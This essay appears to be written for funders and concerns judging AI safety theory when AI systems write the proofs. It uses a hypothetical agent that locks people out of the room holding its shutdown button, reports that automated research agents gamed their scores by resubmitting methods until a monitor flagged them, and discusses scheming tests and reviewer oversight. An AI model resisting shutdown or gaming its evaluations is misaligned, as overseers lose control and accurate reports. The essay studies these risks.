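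Real progress on safety can also raise the overall risk if it makes people too willing to use a system. Suppose a company has a 50% chance of releasing a system that would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, so the overall risk is 10%. A new theory lowers the chance of catastrophe after release to 15%, but it reassures the company so much that the chance of release rises to 80%. The overall risk is now 12%, even though the system is safer. Theory that shows people when not to rely on a system avoids this problem because it makes a release less likely.

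One theorist who replied to Ngo compared work in the field to assembling a dangerous machine, where the dangerous parts should go in last. On this view, researchers should start with the parts of a theory of agents that don't help anyone build an agent. The theorist added that this may no longer be practical, because safety researchers might need theories they can apply quite soon. A theory that is close to practical use is more likely to arrive in time, but it is also easier for everyone else to use. Resolution plans to publish openly by default, after checking each result for harmful uses. A funder can require such a check in the grant agreement, before anyone knows the results.

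## Judging theory when AI systems supply the proofs

In 2016, Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers how long someone else would need to get MIRI's results. That question is much less useful now, because AI systems can prove many theorems in a few hours. Funders who used to ask mainly whether a proof was correct and hard to find should now put that effort into examining the definitions, assumptions and tests.

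### What AI systems did in mathematics in 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI says the model worked for an average of three hours on each result, as Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) reports. About 45% of the papers came with code for Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

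Turning an ordinary proof into code of that kind has also become much faster. Hales (2026) estimates in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the tightest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

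Mathematicians had stated the Kepler conjecture and Fermat's Last Theorem precisely long before anyone proved them, but people who study agency have few open problems stated that precisely.

### What a checked proof settles

A proof checker confirms that a theorem follows from its definitions, but people still have to check that the definitions mean what they seem to mean. Xena gives a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. This version states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. The statement is false, although it looks right, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

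That slip does little harm, because nobody can prove a false statement, and someone would soon ask why the proof fails. A slip that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. Suppose a researcher defines an agent as accepting shutdown if it stops whenever someone presses its shutdown button. An agent that locks everyone out of the room with the button meets this definition, because nobody can press it. An AI system could prove that the agent accepts shutdown, and Lean would correctly accept the proof.

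In established mathematics, a successful proof can be evidence that the definitions are right. The company Axiom recently produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and Xena knew of nobody who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof counts as evidence because mathematicians already believed the theorem, and a mistake in the list of groups would probably have made the formal statement false. Nobody knows nearly as well which theorems about agents ought to be true.

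The code may also prove something other than the paper's main theorem. Xena counted 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did. For example, the code that accompanies a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, has one of the paper's corollaries as its main result. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) add in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that many of the written and formal versions differ in subtle or significant ways, and that most of the written ones are impenetrable.

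The mathematician Benjamin Friedman believes theorems that Lean has checked, but in Proofs and Prompts he calls this basically an appeal to authority. A funder loses little by trusting Lean, having always relied on referees to check proofs. The greater loss is what people learned by writing the proofs themselves. Avigad and colleagues say that part of the joy of formalising a proof by hand is finding that one's concepts could be better. A theorist who spent a year on the shutdown theorem would probably have thought of the locked room. If an AI system produces the proof in an afternoon, people may start using the theorem before anyone has thought about it for a year.

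### A period when proof runs ahead

In May 2026 Yudhister Kumar argued that safety researchers should prepare for a period when AI systems are much better at mathematics than at AI research. He expected that by early 2027 an AI system would solve almost any well-specified mathematical problem more efficiently than nearly every human expert. For AI research he used forecasts from the group AI Futures, whose median date for a superhuman AI researcher was December 2028. Between those dates, people might be able to verify and understand AI systems faster than automated research could make those systems more capable.

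Kumar thought ordinary methods might be enough if alignment is easy, but that mathematical guarantees are worth more if it is hard, and that cheap proofs make them easier to get. However, he thought almost nobody was building the tools to turn $100 million of computing into mathematics that matters for safety. He thought one of the main obstacles was a shortage of good specifications, which are precise statements of what to prove.

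His forecast about mathematics has held up well so far, since OpenAI's release came within five months. The replies mostly challenged the idea that better proofs would help. One critic thought the main difficulty was turning a scientific or philosophical problem into a mathematical one. In this critic's view, even physics and economics have few precise problems whose solutions would excite people in the field. The critic knew of basically none in AI safety whose solution would help much, though finding a single important and tractable one might be enough. Another critic thought that alignment needed better concepts more than guarantees, and that AI could become superhuman at proofs without being good at inventing concepts.

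Logical counterfactuals illustrate the critics' point, since a theorist who studies them has to describe an object that doesn't exist. A commenter on *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a post about how AI is affecting the profession, points out that someone must use philosophy to list the properties such an object should have before there is anything to prove. Other problems in agent foundations are well defined but hopelessly hard, because they concern arbitrary computer programs. The commenter thinks researchers need versions of these problems that are tractable and still relevant to AI.

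AI systems can also write the problems. Claude and GPT generated more than 100 pages of open problems during work on the invitation *Math for AI safety*, and these are now public for mathematicians to work on. The list could bring people into the field, but its length makes it more important to know which solutions would change anyone's decision.

Two agent foundations researchers who regularly tried language models on their work reported earlier in 2026 that the models were good at finding known facts and writing code for simple experiments, but almost always useless for anything new. This is the experience of one small team, which was still testing the newest models, but it fits the claim that concepts are harder to get than proofs.

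Kumar agreed that alignment needs conceptual insight, but replied that quick proofs help people gain that insight by letting them find out what a definition implies. Game theorists could work out the equilibria of many more games, and moral philosophers could test the consequences of their theories. He accepted that some subjects, such as the properties of minds, are still far from having adequate mathematics. He saw more immediate promise in problems that are closer to having it, such as breaking a neural network down into its working parts.

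This answers part of the objection well. A researcher could ask an AI system for agents that meet the definition of accepting shutdown but still resist it, and the system might find the locked room within minutes. A theorem that used to be a reasonable 18-month milestone might take a day. But somebody still has to recognise that the locked room is a bad outcome, and no number of such examples can show that trained models behave like the agents in the definition.

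Selection also becomes a problem when AI systems can produce proofs easily. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, so roughly nine in ten led to none of the published results. A correct proof is correct however many other problems the model failed to solve, but selection matters when the system is also searching through definitions.

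Suppose an AI system tries 100 definitions of accepting shutdown, and ten of them capture what people mean. The other 90 are often easier to satisfy, so the system proves a safety theorem for 45 of those and for only two of the ten. All 47 proofs are correct, but only two use a definition that captures what people mean. A researcher who needed months for each proof would have had to pick the most plausible definition before starting.

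### Resolution's plan

Resolution, the nonprofit with the $160 million grant, wants to automate much of its research, and it sees theory and experiments as two ways to catch false progress. A theory explains some results and predicts others, and experiments test the predictions. Resolution expects its theories to be toy versions of reality, so it thinks even a formal proof couldn't justify full confidence.

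One of Resolution's aims is to prove that a training method's chance of producing unsafe behaviour becomes tolerably low as training time and data increase. Resolution does not expect to prove this for neural networks. It wants to find a proof under simpler assumptions and then bring real training as close to those assumptions as it can. This is sensible, since theories have tended to work better when their users could shape the system to fit the theory.

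In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Resolution's founder Geoffrey Irving described an experiment that exposed a gap in a theory. Beth Barnes, then at OpenAI, had pairs of people debate the answer to a physics problem in front of a judge who didn't know it. One winning strategy was to give a long, complicated argument that sounded right but contained a flaw neither debater could find. The honest debater could only say that something seemed wrong, and the other could ask why nobody could point to the flaw. A proof that assumed perfect debaters would have missed this problem, which theorists can now easily model, though nobody has a good solution.

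Checking ideas with both a proof and an experiment can remove most of the unsound ones. Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 ideas, ten of them sound, and the proof and the experiment each let through 90% of the sound ideas and 10% of the others. If their errors are independent, about eight sound ideas and ten unsound ones pass both, few enough for people to examine closely. But suppose half of the unsound ideas that pass the proof do so because of a bad definition, and the experiment uses the same definition. Then about 54 unsound ideas pass both. To avoid this, the experiment has to measure what people care about in a way that doesn't depend on the theory.

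Irving told 80,000 Hours that theory may be easier to automate than experiments, because a computer can check a proof and developers can reward a model for getting it right. That argument doesn't cover the choice of definitions, which Resolution itself thinks may be the hardest part of mathematics. Resolution plans to rely on the judgement of experienced researchers for that, and compares this with giving successful professors larger laboratories so that their good taste in problems guides more work.

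Resolution isn't confident that automation will work in time, even if the AI systems have no hidden aims. Its researchers expect some mistakes to be very hard to catch when the only guide is someone's sense of what looks promising.

### How research could mislead without sabotage

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains this worry in detail. Irving, a co-author, is himself betting on automation. The paper imagines AI agents doing more and more of the research behind an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely the next AI system is not to be scheming. It argues that the assessment could be badly wrong even if none of the agents is trying to deceive anyone.

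The argument depends on a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success, so experts reliably agree on whether someone has done it. A fuzzy task has no such criteria, though people may still judge it well. For example, almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't define what a bus looks like. The dangerous tasks are fuzzy ones on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Bowkis and colleagues cite nineteenth-century physicists, who widely accepted that an invisible medium carried light waves, although they lacked evidence for it.

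In a theory paper about agents, proving the theorem is a crisp task, while choosing the definitions and deciding what the theorem means for a trained model are fuzzy ones. A reader who sees that a computer has checked the proof may trust the rest of the paper too much.

Human researchers make mistakes on fuzzy tasks too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why a machine's mistakes may be harder to spot. Training models on people's approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't. Models also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers may not look for them. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal its purpose to the model being tested. Agents can also write more than reviewers have time to read, and later work may depend on arguments that people can't follow.

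Their errors are also likely to be correlated, because copies of one model share the same training and weaknesses. Suppose ten papers each give evidence that a system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten rely on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 10%. OpenAI's three withdrawals were a small example of correlated errors. Retraction Watch reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on.

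Bowkis and colleagues make a good case that this could happen, but they don't measure how often it does. Nobody has compared machine and human errors on the same hard judgements about alignment. Bowkis and colleagues suggest some ways to start. One is to give agents the notes from a finished research project that the model hasn't seen, and compare how well agents and people continue it. Another is for one team to have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers while a second team tries to find them.

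### Automated researchers on measurable failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested automated research where success is easier to measure. It covered ten failures that existing benchmarks already measure, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on small open models, with about half an hour of training per attempt. They weren't allowed to copy the behaviour of a stronger model, and a method didn't count if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

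For all ten failures, the agents' top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents worked with only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a researcher's idea did not help.

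Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unequal. The researchers could not test or revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. The best score from so many attempts is also probably due in part to luck. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied randomly with a standard deviation of two points, the top score would be about five points too high.

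An AI monitor detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. None of the methods the study reports came from a flagged attempt, though nobody knows how many cases the monitor missed.

The study is good evidence that AI agents can do useful alignment work once people have decided how to measure success. It doesn't answer the concern of Bowkis and colleagues, which is about work that nobody knows how to measure. Chen and colleagues say that their results may not extend to such work. The study is also only weak evidence against Resolution's reliance on human judgement, because people chose the benchmarks, even though the researchers' ideas added nothing when the benchmarks were fixed.

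The results also cast some doubt on Kumar's idea of a period in which proof runs ahead. In an early trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The trained model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Developers could use the same cycle of proposing, training and scoring to make models more capable, and Chen and colleagues worry that capability will improve faster than alignment because it is easier to get feedback on. If so, mathematics may not stay ahead of other AI research for long.

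### A checklist for a machine-written theory paper

A funder should first have someone confirm that the formal code compiles and proves the same theorem as the paper. The funder can then take the proof as correct and ask about the rest of the work.

1. **Who chose the definitions, and when?** A person's definition isn't automatically better than a machine's, but someone should have fixed it before the search for a proof began, or explained every later change. The funder can also ask someone outside the project to look for cases like the locked room. If nobody on the team can explain the definition in ordinary words, the paper isn't ready to guide a decision.

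2. **What did the system try and drop?** The paper should come with a list of the definitions, assumptions and theorems that the system abandoned, and the reasons. One success out of three attempts is much more reassuring than one out of 300. Chen and colleagues had each agent write up its method before seeing the score, and a theory team could record its definitions and predictions in the same way.

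3. **Which assumption does the work?** Cheap proofs make this easy to investigate. The funder can have an AI system try to prove the theorem again with each assumption removed, or find a counterexample. If the theorem survives without its only assumption about training, its conclusion doesn't depend on how anyone trains the agent. The assumptions that the theorem can't do without are the ones to check against real models.

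4. **What test outside mathematics has the theory passed?** A second proof doesn't count, and neither does praise from another copy of the same model. The test should be on a trained system and able to rule out simpler explanations, and preferably people who didn't write the paper should run it. If there has been no such test, the funder should pay for one before paying for more theorems.
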